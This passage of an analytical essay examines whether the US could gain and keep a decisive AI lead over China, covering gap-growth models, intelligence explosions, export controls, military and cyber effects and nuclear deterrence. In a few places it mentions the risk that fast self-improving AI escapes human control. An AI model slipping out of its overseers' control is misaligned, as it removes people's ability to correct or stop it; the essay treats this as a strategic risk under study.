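The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's temporary head start, which fades after a period that Sytsma sets. Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks on its own. A negative λ means that the gap shrinks through copying and catch-up investment, and at −0.14 it halves in about five years. A positive λx means that the technology gap grows faster as it gets larger, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that could follow once AI does the research that improves AI.

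The remaining terms connect the gaps. β measures how much the leader learns from using AI, and ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. The income gap, Δy, depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, and μ measures how much of that income gap turns into extra hardware. When the leader's deployment gap exceeds its hardware gap, τ pulls deployment back because there aren't enough chips to run the software.

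Suppose the head start is over and neither side is short of hardware. The gaps then close only if two conditions hold:

λx + λz < 0 and λxλz > βρ

Even a small lead grows unless two conditions hold. First, the technology and deployment gaps, taken together, must tend to shrink by themselves. Second, that tendency must be stronger than the loop in which better technology leads to wider use and wider use leads to better technology.

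In Sytsma's hypothetical "scaling wall" case, AI progress stalls and the leader's advantages fade quickly. In the "development flywheel" case, advantages would fade almost as quickly on their own, but the leader learns a great deal from deployment.

| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λx and λz | −0.25 each | −0.2 each |
| β (learning from use) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ (use encouraged by better technology) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
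| λx + λz | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| What happens to the gap | Closes | Grows |

According to the equations, the gap eventually halves about every four years in the scaling wall. In the flywheel, it doubles about once a year while hardware is plentiful, even though λx is negative and there is no intelligence explosion.

A growth rate like that would soon exhaust the supply of chips. In Sytsma's model, a lead can still grow when hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, provided that βμ exceeds λx(λh + μ). This means that the leader turns income into chips, and chips into better technology, faster than its advantages fade. With Sytsma's other values for the flywheel (μ = 0.1 and λh = −0.2), the two sides are 0.09 and 0.02, so the gap keeps growing, and now takes about four and a half years to double. Sytsma calls this barrier a hardware moat.

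### What the simulations can tell us

Because nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and compared economies where investment responds quickly to higher productivity with those where it responds slowly.

| Length of head start | Gap closes (fast / slow investment) | Income gap reaches 100-fold within 20 years (fast / slow) |
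|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% / 23.6% | 45.8% / 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% / 22.2% | 52.8% / 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% / 20.0% | 56.6% / 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% / 20.2% | 62.0% / 58.4% |

In the remaining runs the gap was growing but had not reached 100-fold. The leader's income in those runs was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's after 20 years, so a growing lead may have little strategic importance for a long time. A 100-fold gap would be overwhelming, because a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

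Lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months made extreme gaps more common but barely changed how often the gap closed. This follows from the equations, in which the feedback terms alone determine whether a gap grows. The gap's starting size affects only how soon it becomes large.

Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent included an intelligence explosion. Runs with an explosion typically took about ten years to reach that gap, though some took only three. Runs without one took a median of about fourteen and a half years, and nearly all of them depended on the hardware moat.

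Sytsma also tested whether a follower could stop the process once the leader's income was five times its own. In the more effective of two strategies, which he calls full-stack denial, the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware supply.

| Strength of the follower's denial | 100-fold gap averted, explosion present | Average delay otherwise | 100-fold gap averted, no explosion | Average delay otherwise |
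|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |

Strong denial worked better when it began well before the fivefold point, averting the outcome in about a quarter of the explosive cases. But these results do not show how well American export controls against China would work, because Sytsma modelled a follower trying to hold back a leader. A follower could do this only if it controlled something the leader's data centres needed, or was willing to damage them.

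These percentages are shares of the assumptions that Sytsma sampled, not probabilities that the event will happen, and he treated every value within a range as equally likely. The range for λx was −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the draws were positive, and a positive λx always makes the gap grow in this model. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a negative λx, and only 82 of those, or about 5.5 percent, reached a 100-fold gap. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion impossible would use the 5.5 percent figure, while someone who thought it certain would expect an extreme gap in most runs.

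The top of the range is itself a rough guess. Sytsma started from the current pace of software progress, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms, and supposed that automated research would make it four times as fast. He then assumed that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The poor results for denial in explosive cases also depend on how strong Sytsma made it. His strong version lowers λx by 0.06, but the positive values he sampled average 0.25, so λx usually stays positive and the gap keeps growing. The 92.8 percent figure for other cases comes from only about eighty runs.

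The equations leave out some forces that would help a follower. Copying might speed up as the gap widens, since there is more to copy, and Sytsma acknowledges that this could turn an endlessly growing gap into a large but limited one. He also omits alliances and third countries, and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and stays under control. The simulations don't start from the real economies of the United States and China. At market exchange rates, American income per person is already more than six times China's, so the fivefold threshold can't be applied literally to these two countries.

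Sytsma writes that the political and military effects of a decisive economic advantage depend on institutions, deterrence and strategic choices, and that the concept "is not a claim about coercive dominance". For example, a country with a hundredth of its rival's income could still have nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI research is accelerating itself

So much depends on λx that evidence about self-improving AI matters more than the simulations. Based on a rough estimate in September, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

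They multiply the effects around each loop. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further 5 percent improvement, which then produces 2.5 percent, and so on. The total gain levels off at about 20 percent. If the first 10 percent produced another 12 percent instead, each round would be larger than the last and progress would keep accelerating. The result therefore depends on whether each improvement leads to one at least as large, which becomes harder as the easier discoveries run out.

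*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, a term from epidemiology. It warns that the speed of progress is a poor guide to this number. Progress can be fast without feeding itself, for example because researchers are highly productive. It can also start feeding itself before anyone sees an acceleration. The rapid growth since 2024 in the length of tasks that AI can complete is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion, and the fairly steady rise of Epoch's index over the same period is weak evidence against one. Better evidence would come from data inside AI companies, such as how much each new model speeds up development of the next. Cunningham and colleagues have listed measurements that companies could feasibly publish.

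They also distinguish narrow from broad improvement. AI systems might become much better at the tasks used to test AI research without improving as much at other valuable work. A developer could then widen its research lead over competitors while its country gained little economically.

If their estimate is right, most of Sytsma's 100-fold gaps depend on a condition that has not yet been met. But if it is met, the capability gap between the two sides' models would widen even if China stayed exactly seven months behind.

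An intelligence explosion might also fail to give any government a usable advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the faster AI improves itself, the greater the risk that people lose control of it. A state that could not control its own systems would have no lead to exploit, although its rivals might still fear those systems.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Davidson gives a different reason that a lead might grow. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, so those growing at the same rate have kept the same relative sizes. He expects AI that can do both mental and physical work to change this, because a country could invest its output in more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to invest. Larger economies would then grow at a faster rate. He notes that most economists do not expect growth to accelerate this much.

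His illustration uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* the time in years and *k* a constant. With invented starting sizes of 30 and 20 and *k* = 0.001, the larger economy first grows at 3 percent a year and the smaller at 2 percent:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
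| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

This formula soon reaches infinity, so no real economy could follow it for long, but Davidson's argument only requires growth to accelerate until one side produces nearly everything. He thinks a country might achieve this without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a single unit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Davidson finds it plausible that AI could raise the United States above half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Breaking off trade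 would be expensive at first, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a bloc that expected its economy to double every year might accept a temporary loss.

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. An AI leader would have plenty of mental labour but would still need factories, machines and workers, most of which are abroad. American companies would make large profits by helping a German factory build robots, for example, and if several companies competed for the work, Germany might keep most of the gains. The new robots would be in Germany, where engineers could take them apart and the government could tax them. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion.

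Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks diffusion would be too slow to matter. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, he argued that people copy technology at human speed, so if the leader were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, a product that took rivals months to copy would be obsolete before they finished. He also expected leaks and spying to decline because AI systems would do the secret work, leaving few people who knew anything worth stealing.

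Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well, and that copying should be easier than inventing because the copier starts with clues. The two disagreed largely about which AI the copiers would have. Kokotajlo was imagining copiers with no comparable systems, or with systems six months old. Davidson accepted that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month gap could be like the leader having a thousand times more researchers, each thinking four times faster. Reverse engineering might then be too slow.

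They still disagreed about what happens when the burst of software progress ends. Followers would get equally good AI some months later, and if building new industries took many years, they would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected the leader's factories to multiply so quickly that it would have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity by then. Davidson was less confident that factories could double within three months so soon after the software breakthrough. He also said that firms such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits or wait and deal with a follower.

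Even a very large software lead may last only until the follower obtains similar software, unless the leader can turn that lead into physical capacity before then.

### Export controls and the 12 to 24 month claim

Davidson thought the most likely way for a leader to block diffusion was for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on China. Anthropic proposed something similar in May 2026, arguing that if the United States enforced its chip controls properly and stopped distillation, it might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. China would then not match a major American model released that year until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic claimed that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression and make agreements with China on AI safety more likely.

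The argument rests on computing power. China cannot buy the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it struggles to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study that found that if the United States tightened export controls, it would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. More chips allow more experiments, so Anthropic expects a lead in hardware to lead to better methods as well.

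American export controls do not fully keep restricted chips from Chinese companies at present. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which is possible because the law covers selling chips but not renting time on them. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to extend the law to such rentals, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper.

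Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. Cheap Chinese models compete with its own, and it wants Congress to make clear that distilling American models is illegal and wants the government to promote American AI abroad. This interest does not make Anthropic's argument wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the company's forecast, for which it gives no calculation.

A rough conversion suggests that the range is possible. If the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold each year, and equal computing power produces equally good models, an elevenfold advantage would amount to a lead of about 21 months. By the same reasoning, the fivefold American advantage that Segal reported for May 2025 would amount to 14 months, but Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, so something has offset roughly half of the expected lag.

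Anthropic would attribute most of that difference to smuggled or rented chips and distillation. If that is right, its policies would recover much of the missing lead. They would achieve less if published research and the skill of Chinese engineers explain more of the difference. Anthropic answers that finding better methods also takes computing power, so a chip shortage would slow those engineers too. It also rejects the concern that controls will push China to build its own chip industry faster, arguing that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips before the controls and still has not caught up.

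Neither of the two main measures would stop Chinese intelligence services from stealing a model's weights. The better the controls worked, the more attractive theft would become, since China would have fewer other ways to keep up. A stolen model would be less useful to a country short of chips, but it could still do tasks that need only a few copies.

A lead in models might also matter less than Anthropic hopes. Sytsma suggests in the newsletter article that export controls aimed at the best models may be necessary but not sufficient, because China has shown it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a large scale. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services.

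## How large an AI lead would bring superiority in conventional and cyber war

Anthropic hopes the United States can hold an AI lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Some writers think a lead of that size would decide a war, while others expect it to make little difference on the battlefield. They disagree about how much AI would speed up weapons research and how well militaries could use the results.

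### The case for a short lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, which would make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner's benchmark is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and by his account the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi troops, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, which gave the coalition guided bombs, early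 stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If an intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might suffice, because superhuman hacking could disable an enemy's forces before the leader had built many new weapons.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reached a similar figure without assuming that one project would have an intelligence explosion by itself. He supposed that AI progress would be spread across many countries and companies, as in the Industrial Revolution, but would be 10 to 100 times faster. He also judged that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete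 by 1860. If a lead of 30 years was enough then, 3 years would be enough at ten times the speed, and about four months at a hundred times. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

He admitted that he was not a historian. Warships are a favourable example for his argument because they fight in the open, where the better gun and thicker armour usually win, but a state that wants to conquer the world also has to hold cities.

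Kokotajlo later withdrew part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two AI projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind provides 90 percent of the acceleration and pushes both cars equally, the distance grows only slightly and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind is like public research for a project that takes most of its ideas from it. Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century.

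The correction makes a lead harder to keep but doesn't change how large it needs to be. Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of four months to three years would be enough for anyone who could keep it, and that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research might be able to. Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose forecast Kokotajlo had started from, doubted that a company could. But he agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated.

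### From months of lead to years of technology

The arithmetic behind these estimates is short. Suppose the leader's AI lets its weapons researchers work at *m* times the follower's speed, and that *L* years pass before the follower has equally good AI. The leader makes *m* × *L* years of progress at the old pace in that time and the follower makes *L*, so the leader's extra technology is

years of technology gained = (*m* − 1) × *L*

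| Leader's research speed (*m*) | Gain from a 7-month lead | Lead needed for 20 years of technology | Lead needed for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 20 years | 30 years |
| 4 | 1.8 years | 6.7 years | 10 years |
| 10 | 5.3 years | 2.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 30 | 17 years | 8 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 58 years | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |

If research ran ten times as fast (*m* = 10), a lead of three years, Aschenbrenner's upper figure, would produce a technology gap about like that of 1991. With his lower figure of one year, research would have to run at least 21 times as fast. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which would give the United States about five years of technology at *m* = 10. Anthropic's 12 to 24 months would give 9 to 18 years. For a seven-month lead to produce a gap of 20 to 30 years, research would have to run 35 to 52 times as fast.

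Nobody knows what *m* will be. In a February 2026 OpenAI paper on national power, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues imagine AI speeding up submarine detection tenfold. They also describe wide disagreement among experts. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan suspect that AI could slow science down, because researchers might keep flawed theories for longer if AI could still make good predictions from them. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements that could settle the question.

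One reason to expect a high *m* is that AI would allow many more attempts at ambitious research. Such research used to need large teams of scarce experts, so governments could make only a few attempts. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that an AI system is worth running even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of a good human team's chance of success. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance and the attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success. An advantage in weapons research would then depend heavily on computing power, where the United States is well ahead.

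Physical testing limits how much AI can speed up weapons development, because engineers have to fly missiles and shoot at armour to find out whether a design works. If such tests take up a quarter of a development programme and AI can't shorten them, the programme can run at most four times as fast. A seven-month lead in AI would then put the leader less than two years ahead in technology.

The leader also has any particular weapon to itself for only about half a year. Once the follower has the same AI, it too does research at ten times the old speed, and can reproduce the leader's extra five years of progress in a little over six months. The leader will have made further progress by then, so the gap remains.

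### What decided the Gulf War

A technological gap of 20 to 30 years may not have been enough to keep the coalition's losses so low in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition suffered fewer than one death for every 3,000 soldiers, under a tenth of Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle concluded that the losses were this low because advanced technology was combined with a large difference in skill, and that neither would have had the same effect alone.

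Part of his evidence is that coalition units with older equipment also had very low losses. So did some US Marines who fought in M60 tanks, an earlier generation than the army's M1s, or in lightly armoured vehicles. The Iraqis, by contrast, made basic mistakes. Even the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled sand in front of their tanks, which made the positions easier to spot and did not stop American shells. They also posted too few lookouts ahead of their lines, so American tanks took many crews by surprise.

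Biddle also used computer simulations of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed a dug-in Iraqi force with very few losses. When the simulated Iraqis had proper positions and adequate warning, American losses rose sharply even though the Americans kept all their technology. American losses also rose when the Iraqis made their historical mistakes but the Americans lacked some of their advanced equipment. Better technology made mistakes much more damaging, so an army that made fewer would have suffered less.

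Aschenbrenner's comparison therefore applies best to an opponent that fights as badly as Iraq did. China's armed forces have not fought a major war since 1979, and outsiders can't be sure how well they would perform. AI might also reduce the difference in skill. A system seven months or even several years behind the leader's might prevent the most damaging errors, because reminding a commander to post lookouts doesn't require the best model.

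The coalition's soldiers had also had time to learn their equipment. The first M1 tanks entered service in 1980, more than ten years before the war.

### Fielding time

Fielding time is how long a military needs to turn an available AI capability into forces that can use it. The earlier example of a follower that put new models to use faster than the leader follows a simple formula:

lead in the field = lead in models + follower's fielding time − leader's fielding time

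If the leader is 7 months ahead in models but needs 36 months to field an improvement, and the follower needs 24, the follower's forces get the improvement 5 months before the leader's (7 + 24 − 36 = −5).

Faster research would make slow fielding a greater disadvantage. Suppose both sides do research at ten times the old speed, and the leader's laboratories are 63 months of ordinary progress ahead. The leader's forces use discoveries that are three years old, while the follower's use discoveries that are two years old. At the new speed, that one-year difference equals 120 months of ordinary progress, which exceeds the leader's laboratory lead and puts the follower's forces 57 months ahead. AI could also shorten fielding times, for instance by writing the software that connects new systems to old ones, which would make the result less extreme.

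The figures of 24 and 36 months are invented placeholders for data that nobody has published. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, states that a lead of a few months is almost meaningless militarily because armed forces take years to absorb AI, but it gives no measurements. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, the advantage moves to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to command systems. A three-month gap between models could disappear that way. Estes also said that most military AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and a system that people trust in operations.

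Former officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed for OpenAI often said the same. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, thought AI's military effect depended mainly on assimilation, and compared a military that can't adopt it to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. A lead in models helps directly with technological change, but CSET, the Georgetown research centre that counted Chinese military contracts, also lists new military systems, new ways of operating and changes in organisation as components of a military revolution.

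It is unclear whether the United States or China fields military AI faster. The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology companies to work for the military tomorrow, while the United States would have to pass a law first. This exaggerates the difference, since the Pentagon already buys from the main American developers. In January 2026 it also adopted a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly. China has its own difficulties. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies integration as the key to "intelligentization", the Chinese military's plan to build AI into its forces.

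Some of the best models can't yet run on the battlefield. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so they can't run inside weapons or sensors, and an enemy would try to cut the connection early in a war. The US Army's ARIA project, announced in March 2026 to develop AI that works when communications fail, is still at an early stage. Until such systems exist, a lead in the largest models will help headquarters more than units at the front.

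Fielding time also varies by use. A staff can adopt new planning software within weeks, while a new class of warship takes a decade or more. Governments could at least measure the computing part of this time, and Pruet and colleagues propose tracking how long it takes from a government's decision to use the country's chips for a national purpose until the chips are ready.

Adopting AI quickly has some deterrent value of its own. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) argues that because much of the relevant technology is commercial and publicly available, how fast the United States and its allies field it may decide the next war or prevent it.

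### The limits of intelligence in battle

Even after an army fields superior AI, its better decisions may win fewer battles than expected. Weisiger argues that armies that act predictably do worse in war, so competent enemies learn to vary what they do. Suppose a defender tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to guard with its reserves. An attacker with better AI will still run into them half the time, unless it can see where they went.

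Famous strokes of military genius also involved luck. In 1940 Germany deceived France and Britain about where its main attack would come and sent its tanks through the Ardennes forest. If the Allied generals had recognised the plan sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. AI might have identified this plan as Germany's best option, but it could still have failed. Weisiger also expects early military AI to have blind spots that a determined enemy would find, as current systems sometimes fail at simple reasoning.

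The coin-toss example does not rule out AI winning by seeing more. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI will favour finding forces over hiding them. According to ScienceBlog's summary of the report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they expect armies to use AI to organise deception. It could coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and troop movements timed for when satellites are out of view. They add that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, a type for which no known method guarantees a fast exact answer in every case.

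That mathematical point is weaker than it sounds, because a commander rarely needs an exact answer. Suppose an army hides 20 real missile batteries among 380 decoys. An attacker who can't tell them apart hits a real one with 5 percent of its shots. If better AI rules out nine in ten decoys and never rejects a real battery, 58 targets remain and the hit rate rises to 34 percent. The attacker still wastes most of its missiles, but it needs only about a seventh as many to destroy each battery. The defender could restore the old odds with about ten times as many decoys, so the attacker's advantage depends partly on how much decoys cost.

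Numbers can make up for inferior technology in open combat too. Burdette and colleagues use a model of attrition called Lanchester's square law, in which

fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

The number is squared because a larger force both has more weapons firing and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In ScienceBlog's example, 300 autonomous fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, face 950 cheap drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win, with about 300 left. The ninefold figure comes from comparing Germany's Me 262 jet with the American P-51 Mustang in the Second World War, and the RAND analysts think it is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent.

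By this law, China would need only twice as many drones to offset an AI lead that made each American drone four times as effective. China's lead in industrial robots suggests it might be able to build that many. The cheaper fleet might even save money. The report estimates that China's crewed J-20 jet would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter resembling the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s. But the law assumes that every unit can reach and shoot at the enemy, so it overstates the larger force's advantage when distance, fuel or surprise keeps some of that force out of the fight.

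Aschenbrenner also expects the leader to have a numerical advantage, because robot factories could produce billions of drones. This is possible, but it requires a lead in industry as well as in AI models.

Weisiger also objects that successful weapons attract countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides countered drones with jamming equipment and simple nets. A leader whose designs changed ten times as fast might stay ahead of such countermeasures, since the enemy would be building nets against drones the leader had already replaced. Weisiger's examples mostly involve armies with comparable technology, so they are good evidence against expecting a five-year technological lead to decide a war between the United States and China, but weaker evidence about a thirty-year lead.

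He concedes that AI would widen the gap between militaries that use it well and those unprepared for modern war, as Iraq's was. He expects smaller gains against an advanced military, partly because much of the benefit of speed comes from AI well short of AGI, and the follower would have such AI too. He also thinks AI could make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. A modest lead may therefore be more useful for deterrence by denial than for invasion.

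### Cyber leads and staged access

Fielding time matters much less in cyber operations than in conventional war, because an agency can run a new model on the computers it already has. If both sides need one month to start using a new model, a seven-month lead in models remains a seven-month lead in use. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive is therefore most plausible for cyber operations, where the measured lag in ability is four to seven months.

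A cyber lead can give defenders a head start. A more capable model finds unknown weaknesses in software, and whoever has it first can repair them before others can find them. Developers tried to use their leads this way in 2026. In April Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general release and offered it to selected companies and maintainers of important software through Project Glasswing. In September OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a similar reason.

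Such staged access gives defenders only as long as the lead lasts to repair weaknesses, so its value depends on how fast they repair them. The table uses invented repair speeds to show what share of the weaknesses would still be open when the follower caught up, assuming defenders learned of all of them at the start.

| Time to repair half of the remaining weaknesses | Still open after a 4-month lead | Still open after a 7-month lead |
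|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% |
| 4 months | 50% | 30% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

A large software company that updates its products automatically may be near the top row. A hospital or power station that can't easily shut down its old equipment may be near the bottom, where even a doubled lead would leave many weaknesses open. Publishing a repair can also draw attention to the weakness, which makes organisations that are slow to install it less safe than before. Cyber conflict therefore still involves fielding time, mainly for the defence.

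Software built with better tools might have fewer weaknesses. According to ScienceBlog's description of the RAND report, this could eventually favour defenders, who must now protect millions of lines of code while an attacker needs only one flaw. But the report warns that AI security systems would become targets, and that an enemy who took control of one could gain access to the whole network.

If an American developer shares a model only with American and allied organisations, Chinese companies benefit when those partners repair software that everyone uses, but no one uses the model to repair China's own systems. The US government might also learn of weaknesses in those systems. China could not easily tell whether the US government was using its lead to fix weaknesses or to collect them, and might have to plan as if it were collecting them.

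Using a cyber lead for attack also has limits. Weisiger points out that AI cannot reliably reach computers that have no connection to other networks. He adds that Russia, a capable attacker with strong reason to try, has not disabled Ukrainian society through cyberattacks. But Russia's attackers were humans with some help from software, and a much better AI model might do more. A temporary disruption at the start of a war could also matter, but the leader would need conventional forces ready to exploit it.

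### The rival one step behind

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the first country to reach AGI may not dominate everyone else, though people who want to race to AGI often assume it will. AI may improve through many small levels, none of which gives a country a decisive advantage over a rival one level below. A country at level 30 might still dominate one at level 15, even if no single step between them was decisive. They cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones.

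The number of levels between a leader and a follower seven months behind depends on the speed of progress. If each level takes six months, the follower is about one level behind. If an intelligence explosion cuts that to two weeks, the follower is fifteen levels behind. The objection is therefore strongest if progress stays gradual. For the fast case, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on their argument about losing control of AI.

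Pruet and colleagues raise the related possibility of "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics". They don't define these thresholds, but they contrast AI that improves gently as resources grow with AI that improves abruptly, in which case a small lead matters far more. They also describe an intermediate kind, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas such as cyber security. A country could cross a threshold in one of these areas while remaining ordinary in others. However, they note that abilities such as mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together, so the first country past one threshold might be the first past many.

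Their clearest example of a threshold concerns planning. In war, some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several decisions later, as when an army changes its supply routes and later finds it can't support an attack. If a side has to plan eight decisions ahead to see the danger, improving from seven to eight lets it avoid the mistake, while improving from eight to twelve makes no further difference in this case.

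Deterrence can begin at a threshold even if the technology behind it improves gradually. In the earlier island example, the follower valued the island at 100 and expected an attack to bring losses worth 40. If the leader's AI affects only the follower's chance of success, the follower is deterred once that chance falls below 40 percent. Better defences that lowered the chance from 50 percent to 41 would not stop the attack, but a further drop to 39 percent would. The leader might therefore spend years on AI with no visible effect on the follower's plans, then see a large effect from a minor advance.

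That threshold also depends on how much the follower values the target. If the follower valued the island at 200 instead of 100, the leader would have to reduce the follower's chance of success to below 20 percent. A lead large enough to protect an uninhabited island might therefore be too small to protect Taiwan, which the Chinese government values far more.

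## Whether an AI lead could defeat nuclear retaliation

Even if the United States used an AI lead to build better drones, warships and cyber weapons than China, China could still destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy described this as a limit on how far one state can coerce another, and it can protect even a very poor state. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he noted that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic strength, yet have little ability to make it do things it strongly opposes.

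If AI removed the threat of nuclear retaliation, it would also remove a limit on the leading state's power. Goldstein and Salib therefore think the fate of nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first (*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025). They argue that if deterrence survives, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. They also argue that if AI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because governments will take large risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

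### What a disarming attack must do

A counterforce strike aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists what the attacker would have to do. It must find and destroy submarines at sea and truck-mounted missile launchers, which survive by hiding. It must also destroy missiles in silos, whose locations are known but which withstand almost anything except a direct hit. It must finish before the other side launches on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the first warhead lands. Its defences must then stop every missile that survives. Pimpale adds that the attacker's leaders must be willing to break the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

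Suppose a follower has 300 warheads. The attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one before launch, and its missile defences stop 80 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented and generous to the attacker. The expected number of warheads that arrive is

300 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.6

An average below one may sound like success. But each warhead has a 0.2 percent chance of arriving, and if their fates are independent, the chance that at least one arrives is

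1 − (1 − 0.002)^300 ≈ 45 percent

| Follower's warheads | Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Expected to arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
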